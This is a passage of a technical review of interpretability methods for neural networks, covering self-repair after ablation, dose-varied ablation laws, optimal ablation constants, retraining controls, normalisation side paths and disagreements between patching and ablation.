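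*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already traced some self-repair to erasure by an attention head. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, lowers the logit of a token if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This makes the model's confidence more accurate on ordinary text. If a researcher removes the head that made the prediction, head 10.7 has nothing to suppress. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism and the rest to other mechanisms.

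Rushing and Nanda likewise conclude that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They also propose how genuine takeover could arise. Perhaps each layer corrects errors that remain in the residual stream. A head that completes a task would then also signal that the task is done. Without that head, the task would remain undone, and a later head with the same ability would complete it.

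Some of their evidence supports this. Certain heads contribute less when the experimenters add the heads' own output to their input, as if that contribution had already been made. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in other kinds of text, and they do so in the original task when they receive the input that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda report informally that some basic heads, including those that continue repeated sequences, seem to have no replacements, so the proposal may apply only to some tasks.

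### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026, that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, later components respond to the removed component's signal in the same way before and after the ablation, and the ablation changes only the strength of that signal.

An ordinary ablation cannot test this because it compares only the intact and ablated states. A component that switches on when the signal disappears can give the same results in both states as one that responds gradually to the signal's strength. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

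Four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens (such as "true" and "True") minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activity with its activity on the partner statement reduced the score by 53% to 57%.

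The dose λ describes how much of the core's normal signal remains. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. When the model reads the true statement, the doses mean:

| Dose λ | Core's activity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | intact |
| +0.5 | 4 | signal halved |
| 0 | 3 | midway, so no information about the verdict |
| −1 | 1 | inverted: the core indicates "false" |

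At dose λ, the neuron's activity is the midpoint of its two values plus λ times half their difference, here 3 + 2λ. Any replacement value corresponds to some dose. Setting this neuron to zero would be a dose of −1.5, which removes the signal and also pushes the activity below its value on the false statement.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They replaced its activity with its activity on the partner statement, where they had changed the core by the same proportion, and recorded how far the score fell. A positive contribution, E, means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They found that the results approximately follow a straight line:

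E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope γ is how strongly the component responds to the core, and in which direction. It is the same at every dose, including in the intact model. A component with a positive γ is a relay, because it passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution falls as the core's signal grows.

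One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma has own = −0.33 on true statements and γ = −0.73. The line gives:

- E(+1) = −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06
- E(0) = −0.33
- E(−1) = −0.33 + 0.73 = +0.40

Removing the core's signal (a dose of 0) raises this neuron's contribution by 0.73, but the neuron still opposes the right verdict, only less strongly. It has not taken over the core's work, though an ordinary ablation study would count the increase as self-repair. At a dose of −1, the core indicates "false", and the neuron supports "true" because it is still opposing the core.

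The line is only approximate even for this neuron, which Ahmad and colleagues chose as one of their clear examples. In the intact model, the neuron's measured contribution was −1.42, but the line predicts −1.06, so the fit understates its opposition by a quarter. At −1 the measured value was +0.47, close to the prediction.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that could receive the core's output. Most were single MLP neurons, and most of the others were parts of attention heads. The team fitted the lines to the results at doses +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at +0.5 and −0.5. The last column shows how much of the variance in the held-out results the lines explained.

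| Model | Components | Reliable slopes | Counterweights | Relays | R² on new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

The lines predicted this well only with separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using the average.

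The experimenters also applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten other heads in the known circuit come late enough to receive the core's output. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the others were documented backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The second negative name mover's response was curved, apparently because much of the core's signal reaches it through head 10.7. Its response also became nearly straight when the experimenters included head 10.7 in the core.

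These results are good evidence that many later components respond gradually to the core, but the exact shape of the response is less certain. A curve with one extra term, drawn through the same three doses, fitted the new results about six times better than the straight line by the paper's measure of error. Ahmad and colleagues accept that they have not shown the line to be better than other smooth curves. Each result is also an average over hundreds of statements, so a component that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement, could appear to respond gradually.

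The law holds only between doses of −1 and +1, the range between the core's values on the two statements. Beyond −1, most components respond less than the line predicts. Ordinary ablations can fall outside this range. Replacing the core's activity with its average produced doses as large as 5.1 for some pairs, because a given change counts as a large dose when that activity hardly differs between the two statements.

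It is also unclear how common counterweights are in language models. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress recognisable words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong". Components with no such vocabulary might behave differently, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may reflect the selection. In the larger models, they studied only one task, at a single position in the text. In GPT-2 small, the results depend partly on including the intact model's scores in the fit. Without them, two of the ten heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a reliable slope appeared for a head that comes before the core and cannot receive its output.

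### Whether one explanation is enough

A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model. If own is 1.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes 0.5 in the intact model and 1.5 once the core's signal is gone. It supports the answer more strongly when the signal is missing, as one would expect of a backup.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to be like this. As a group, they already supported the right answer before the ablation and supported it more strongly afterwards, so "ceasing to oppose" does not describe them well, even though five of them have negative slopes. That phrase does describe head 10.7. The experiments suggest that these backups respond gradually and that the response is already present in the intact model, but not that the heads do no backup work.

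The account also leaves out the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the response in the three components they checked. But they replaced the core's activity with values linked to the opposite answer, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. They acknowledge that rescaling matters when researchers delete a component. Self-repair after an ordinary ablation can therefore have at least two causes, even if every later neuron follows the law exactly.

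Evidence from undamaged models supports constant opposition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. Strengthening a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and weakening it made the next layer oppose it less, in a nearly linear relationship.

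When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution completely, the next layer sometimes began to write in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model. This would happen if the next layer's opposition fell linearly as the contribution shrank and reached zero before the contribution was gone. They say it could also come from a separate self-repair mechanism, or from putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They did not find the general pattern of opposition in GPT-2, so that pattern cannot explain the backups there.

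*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence for two separate mechanisms. The experimenters removed, one after another, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As they did so, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero. They then left the retrieval heads in place but removed those heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, as one would expect if the copy-suppression heads respond directly to the retrieval heads, but the backup heads did not contribute more. Whatever activates the backup heads must therefore reach them at least partly by another route, perhaps through components in between. This experiment does not show whether the backup heads respond gradually or all at once.

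### What the dispute changes

On either account, the total effect of an ablation is smaller than what the component writes directly to the output, but it is misleading only if the later component is compensating. In the erasure example, x adds 1 and the later component subtracts 1, so the intact model gains nothing from x. The total effect of zero accurately measures x's net contribution, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. In the takeover example, the intact model's output comes entirely from x, and the total effect of zero fails to show this, as in the philosophers' cases of preemption.

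Removing the later component from the intact model distinguishes these two extremes. The output rises if the component was erasing and stays the same if it was a silent backup. The backups in GPT-2 small fit neither extreme, because removing them one at a time from the intact model lowered the logit difference on the whole. For components like these, reducing the signal partway is more informative, because a component that responds gradually will already have changed when the signal is halved, while one that switches on only past a threshold may not have.

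The dispute matters less to a researcher who only wants to know which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded, particularly if self-repair hides some components' effects more than others'.

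Constant opposition could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, so the strength of the intervention varied. If later components respond in proportion to that strength, their responses will vary too. Ahmad and colleagues show how this would work for true and false statements, where the signal has only two normal values. They have not shown that it explains the variation on ordinary text, where a head may carry many different signals.

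If the response already exists in the intact model, researchers should be able to predict it before removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues partly did so using only the models' weights. They measured how closely the direction in which the core writes matches the directions that each later component reads. Components with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match does not indicate whether a slope is positive or negative, so researchers can use it to predict which components will respond strongly, but not whether they will soften the damage or add to it.

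Finding the sign requires an intervention, but not necessarily an ablation. If the law holds, halving the core's signal is enough to estimate the slope and predict the effect of removing the signal entirely. This would not work for a component that stays inactive until the signal is completely gone, and Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out such components.

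## Auditing a head ablation: what is removed, what replaces it and what it is compared with

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a January 2026 review, describes how researchers turned to head ablation partly because a simpler method, looking at which words a head attends to, proved unreliable. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns can produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the words that receive the most attention often makes little difference. Head ablation avoids this problem because researchers change the head and measure the effect. The review calls it "the strongest available method" for testing explanations of how a model works.

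The review's best evidence comes from interventions with selective effects. Basile and colleagues identified heads associated with particular topics. Removing the heads associated with countries made a model worse at geography questions but not at other questions. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did.

The review argues that if performance drops without a head, the head must have been contributing causally. This follows only if the researcher removed only that head and the drop comes from the missing output, not from the value that replaced it. The review accepts that zeroing a head can put a model into states that never occurred in training. It also notes that the usual criteria for a good explanation assume that components do not interact.

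### Removing one head or a mixture of all twelve

An audit by Huang shows that an ablation can fail to remove the intended head. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer computes 64 numbers. The attention block joins all the heads' numbers into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection, so each resulting number can depend on all 12 heads.

To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the projection. Huang was checking an existing program that zeroed 64 numbers after it. A block with two heads shows the difference. Suppose the heads compute 3 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and their difference:

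| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact block | 4 | 2 |
| First head zeroed before the projection | 1 | −1 |
| First output zeroed after the projection | 0 | 2 |

The last row deletes both heads' contributions to the first output and keeps their contributions to the second, so it does not correspond to removing either head.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads, using the task in which the model repeats a sequence of four words. The effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Two random lists of five would share none 84% of the time, so the faulty method was about as informative as picking heads at random. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, gave the same result, with a correlation of 0.001.

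Huang found the error in only one program, so the audit does not show how common it is. But the error is easy to make and hard to notice, because the faulty version still changes the model's output and produces a ranking. Huang recommends checking directly that the intervention zeroes the chosen head's numbers, leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged, and has no effect once switched off.

### Accuracy near 0% and 100%

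GPT-2 small gave the right word in 99.5% of the copying examples and never gave the right answer to the arithmetic questions that Huang used for comparison. Accuracy on arithmetic therefore could not fall, whichever head Huang removed.

When accuracy is near 100%, it can still fall, but a large loss of confidence may leave it unchanged. The intact model gave the right word a typical probability of 44%. Removing one of Huang's five chosen heads lowered the word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce 44% to about 29%. Accuracy doesn't change if the right word is still the model's first choice at 29%. Huang therefore ranked the heads by the log-probability of the right answer, which can rise or fall at any level of accuracy.

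### Held-out data and matched controls

A researcher who picks the heads with the largest of 144 measured effects will tend to pick heads whose effects were overestimated by chance. Suppose no head had any effect, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five largest measurements would still average about 0.11 nats, but the same five heads would average about zero on a new set of examples.

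Huang avoided this by testing the heads on the half of the examples not used to choose them. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so chance had little influence on the choice. However, both halves used the same sentence pattern and replacement value, so splitting the data cannot reveal an error that either of these causes equally in both halves.

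Besides random heads, Huang compared the chosen heads with others from the same layers:

| Heads removed, one at a time | Average effect (nats) | Middle 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 1,000 same-layer sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads either, so p = 0.001 for each control, the smallest value 1,000 draws can produce. Huang excluded the chosen heads from the same-layer sets, so none could end up in its own control group, and never used a head twice in one set.

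The controls do not show that the heads matter specifically for copying. In GPT-2 small, the evidence that they do was weak (p = 0.078, then 0.274 with more examples).

### Why most of the chosen heads are in early layers

Of the five heads, three are in the first layer (layer 0), one is in layer 1, and one is in the last layer. This pattern is surprising for heads that supposedly copy words, and Huang does not explain it.

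In the copying mechanism that earlier researchers described, one head records, at each word, which word came before it. A head in a later layer uses this record to find where the current word appeared earlier, and copies the word that followed. The second head needs the first one's output, so it cannot be in layer 0. At least three of Huang's five heads therefore cannot perform the final step.

Early heads may provide information that the model needs for almost any task. All later layers can read what a head in layer 0 writes. The 2026 review reports that removing early heads causes failures in later heads that depend on them, while removing late heads has more limited effects.

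Huang's arithmetic results support this explanation. The chosen heads' effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on arithmetic, so their average effect on arithmetic must have been about 0.412 − 0.139 = 0.273 nats, compared with 0.018 for random heads. Removing the chosen heads therefore did much more damage than removing random heads, even on a task the model could not do.

Other heads in the same layers had much smaller effects, so an early position alone does not explain the large ones. An early position also does not rule out a specific role. In DistilGPT2, three of the five chosen heads were also in the first layer, but their average effect was 0.586 nats on copying and only about 0.094 on arithmetic. The effect was clearly specific to copying, at least compared with arithmetic (p = 0.001).

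The ranking may also leave out heads that do the copying, because self-repair can hide the effect of removing a later head. An early head with no substitute will rank higher even if its role is more general.

A large effect in an early layer is therefore good evidence that the model depends on the head, but weak evidence about what the head is for. In the microprocessor study, removing any one of many transistors stopped every game for the same reason. A better test of specificity would compare the effect of removing the head on copying with its effect on several other tasks the model can do, ideally using the same words.

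Huang also used only zero ablation. Repeating the test with mean ablation would show whether the damage comes from losing the constant part of a head's output or the part that varies with the input.

### Four replacement values for one component

Suppose a component outputs 2 when the answer is "yes" and 4 when it is "no", and both answers are equally common. Later layers convert this value into a score, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, so lower is better.

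| Replacement | Component's value | Score for "yes" | Average loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or 4, as appropriate | +3 or −3 | 0.05 | |
| Zero | 0 | +6 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Resampled | 2 or 4, at random | +3 or −3 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Mean | 3 | −2 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Best constant | 2.6 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

All four replacements remove the same information, because the component's value no longer depends on the input. The best constant makes the network give each answer a probability of 50%, as expected if only that information is missing. The other three make it give a higher probability to an answer that is wrong half the time. Replacing the value with zero makes the probability of "yes" higher than it ever is in normal use. The mean does badly because later layers respond to a value of 3 almost as they do to a value of 4.

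Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from misleading information "spoofing". A replacement can spoof by making one input look like another, or by contradicting the other components in a way that the model never encountered in training. They argue that a component's importance should reflect only deletion, so they choose the constant that does the least harm:

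effect under optimal ablation = lowest average loss with any constant in the component's place − average loss of the intact model

In the example, this is 0.69 − 0.05 = 0.64. Li and Janson measure loss by how far predictions move from the intact model's, so the second term is zero. They search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. The average loss with random replacements is an average of the losses with particular constants, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the same information, so any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from the choice of replacement value.

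### How optimal ablation performs

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They also included counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names. This keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the sentence, but researchers have to design suitable sentence pairs for every new task.

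| Replacement | Average increase in loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was only 11% of the effect under zero ablation and 33% of the effect under mean ablation. Most of the effect measured by zero and mean ablation on this task was therefore harm caused by the replacement value. The methods also ranked the components differently, so the choice of replacement affects which components look important.

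The choice of replacement value also matters when researchers judge a circuit by replacing everything outside it. With circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal constants gave 62% less loss than means and 88% less than resampled values. Li and Janson take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

But Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal constants may also activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small weaken this argument, since researchers found them on the same task that Li and Janson studied.

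Optimal ablation also misses redundant components, since a component with a complete substitute still has an effect of zero. Like mean ablation, it gives an effect of zero for a component that writes the same vector on every input.

Some spoofing can also remain if every value a component can take carries definite information for later layers, because no constant then represents "unknown". The method takes a lot of computation, because the constants depend on which other components the researcher has removed. Search methods that test connections one at a time would have to find new constants at every step.

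### Training a model without the component

Researchers often object that an ablation is off-distribution, meaning it puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Li and Janson reply that almost any change to an internal component does this, because a neuron's normal value can usually be predicted from the other neurons in its layer. The state matters only if later layers misinterpret it.

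Training a model with parts missing can keep it from misinterpreting zeros, because it learns to treat zero as "no information". But this produces a different model, which Li and Janson expect to spread each computation over more components, because training rewards it for working when components are removed. That would make the model harder to analyze component by component, though the measurements would be cleaner.

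Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues used retraining as a control in *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026). They studied a model that translates American Sign Language into English from video of the hands, face and body. In each of 1,275 tests, they checked whether the model gave the right translation a higher probability than an alternative that differed in a single respect, such as a number. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

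They first hid parts of the signer from the trained model. Then they trained new models that never saw the face, or saw only the hands. The table shows the percentage of right choices:

| Type of sentence | All cues | Face hidden from trained model | Trained without face | All but hands hidden from trained model | Trained on hands only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
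| Fingerspelled words | 78 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| Questions with "who", "what" etc. | 75 | 76 | 54 | 72 | 63 |
| "If" sentences, signed with hands and eyebrows | 70 | 70 | 89 | 72 | 61 |

Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar input does not explain their results, because retraining brought no consistent improvement. This is convincing for numbers and fingerspelling, where models trained without the face did about as badly as the model trained with the face and tested without it. The face probably provides useful information there, since signers sometimes mouth a word while signing it.

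The two methods give different results for questions. Hiding the face made no difference to the trained model, but a model trained without the face did little better than guessing. For "if" sentences, the model trained without the face did much better than the original. Chance differences between training runs may contribute to these results, and Karabüklü and colleagues leave these cases for future research.

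They also did not retrain a model without the hands, whose removal had the largest effects. Hiding the hands lowered the score from 87% to 61% for numbers and from 78% to 49% for fingerspelling. Some of this drop could come from unfamiliar input, although the hands clearly carry most of the information in such signs.

Without the hands, the model seems to rely on a preference for negated sentences. It preferred a negated translation 69% of the time when the video contained a negation and 66% of the time when it did not. A score above 50% is therefore not evidence that the model still understands the sentence.

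Yes-or-no questions raise the same problem as accuracy near 0% in Huang's audit. When raised eyebrows were the only sign of a question, the model chose the question over the statement 9% of the time, and hiding the eyes and eyebrows did not change that score. The model clearly fails to use the eyebrows well, but a score this low leaves little room for hiding them to show an effect.

### What retraining can and cannot show

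Retraining shows whether a model can learn the task without a cue, while ablation shows how removing the cue affects a particular model that learned with it. Suppose either of two cues is enough to give the right answer, and a model learns to use only one. Hiding that cue ruins the model's performance, but a new model trained without it learns to use the other cue and performs perfectly. The new model's success doesn't show that the original model ignored the first cue.

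If ablation and retraining cause similar losses, unfamiliar input is probably not the main reason for the damage, and the remaining cues cannot replace the missing one. If ablation causes a much larger loss, the ablation may have disrupted the model, or the new model may have learned an alternative that the original did not use, and retraining alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

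### A shared path through normalisation

In some networks, removing a component also removes something that other components provide together. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a genome. These networks are built from convolutional blocks, which combine each position with others up to a certain distance away. To test how much a network needs distant positions, researchers often remove the blocks that reach furthest.

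But distant positions can also influence the result through normalisation. Some normalisation layers rescale every position using an average and a spread calculated over the whole sequence. Each distant position changes the result only slightly, but together they have as much influence as the position itself. If labels come in long runs, the average is very informative because it indicates which label is most common.

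On an artificial task with 4,096 positions, Tian calculated that a network using only nine neighbouring positions could reach at most about 55% accuracy. A network whose convolutions covered only nine positions scored 96.7%, close to the 97.6% possible with the whole sequence, because it also received information from the other positions through normalisation.

The long-range blocks contain normalisation layers of their own, so removing the blocks cuts part of this path too. Tian compared the accuracy lost by removing them from a trained network with the accuracy lost by training a network without them. The networks in the table differed only in how they normalised:

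| Averages taken over | Loss from ablation | Loss from retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 42.5 points | 37.4 points | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 43.7 points | 37.4 points | 1.2 |
| The whole sequence | 41.0 points | 4.5 points | 9.1 |

Ablation gives almost the same result in every row, although networks of the last kind can be trained to do nearly as well without the long-range blocks. Over a wider range of simulated genomes, the loss from ablating these blocks was 8.3 times the loss from retraining without them, and on real human genomes it was 16.1 times. Because the rows differ only in the shared path, this is strong evidence that the path causes the discrepancy.

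Tian says that ablation overstates the long-range blocks' contribution, but also that ablation and retraining answer different questions. The trained network loses 41 points without them, but this does not show that a network needs long-range convolution to do the task. Tian recommends retraining with averages taken separately at each position to see whether the conclusion changes.

This path does not exist in GPT-2 or other ordinary transformers, which normalise each token separately. Tian examined the code of 13 published models for labelling sequences and found the path in two. The path also matters less when labels change often, because an average over the whole sequence then gives little information about any one position.

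### When patching and ablation disagree

Huang suggests activation patching as further evidence of what a head does, but patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simple model in which components add their contributions to a score, and the sign of the score determines the output.

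Suppose a component contributes c(A) on input A and c(B) on input B, and the researcher intervenes while the model processes B. The score then changes by:

- c(A) − c(B), if the researcher patches in the component's value from A
- −c(B), if the researcher removes the component

Patching measures how much a head's contribution differs between the two inputs, and ablation measures how large that contribution is on one of them. A researcher can't infer either quantity from the other.

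In an example based on Khemais's proof, two components each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B. A positive score means "yes" and a negative one means "no". On input B:

| Intervention | First component | Second component | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | no |
| Patch the first from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Remove the first | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | undecided |

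Patching either component changes the answer but removing either one does not, so a researcher who used only patching would think each component decisive, while one who used only ablation would think each dispensable. The components' effects on the score add up, so the interaction is zero and no self-repair is involved. They are redundant only in the sense that either one is enough to keep the answer at "no".

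The disagreement in the example comes from the replacement value, which is the component's value on an opposite input in one case and zero in the other. Khemais describes the disagreement as a difference between changing a model's activity and changing its weights, but also proves that, for a single component, removing the same part of its output in either way gives identical results.

Small transformers trained on an artificial recall task showed the same disagreement. In one, patching the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases. Khemais then edited the weights to remove the part of the MLP's output that differed between the two kinds of question, and the model still answered 57% of the affected questions correctly.

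The formulas are exact only if removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In a real transformer, removing a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Across 39 ablations in the small models, the theory's predictions were less accurate when these interactions were larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). Khemais tried to find a level of interaction below which the theory is reliable, but the threshold that fitted the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25.
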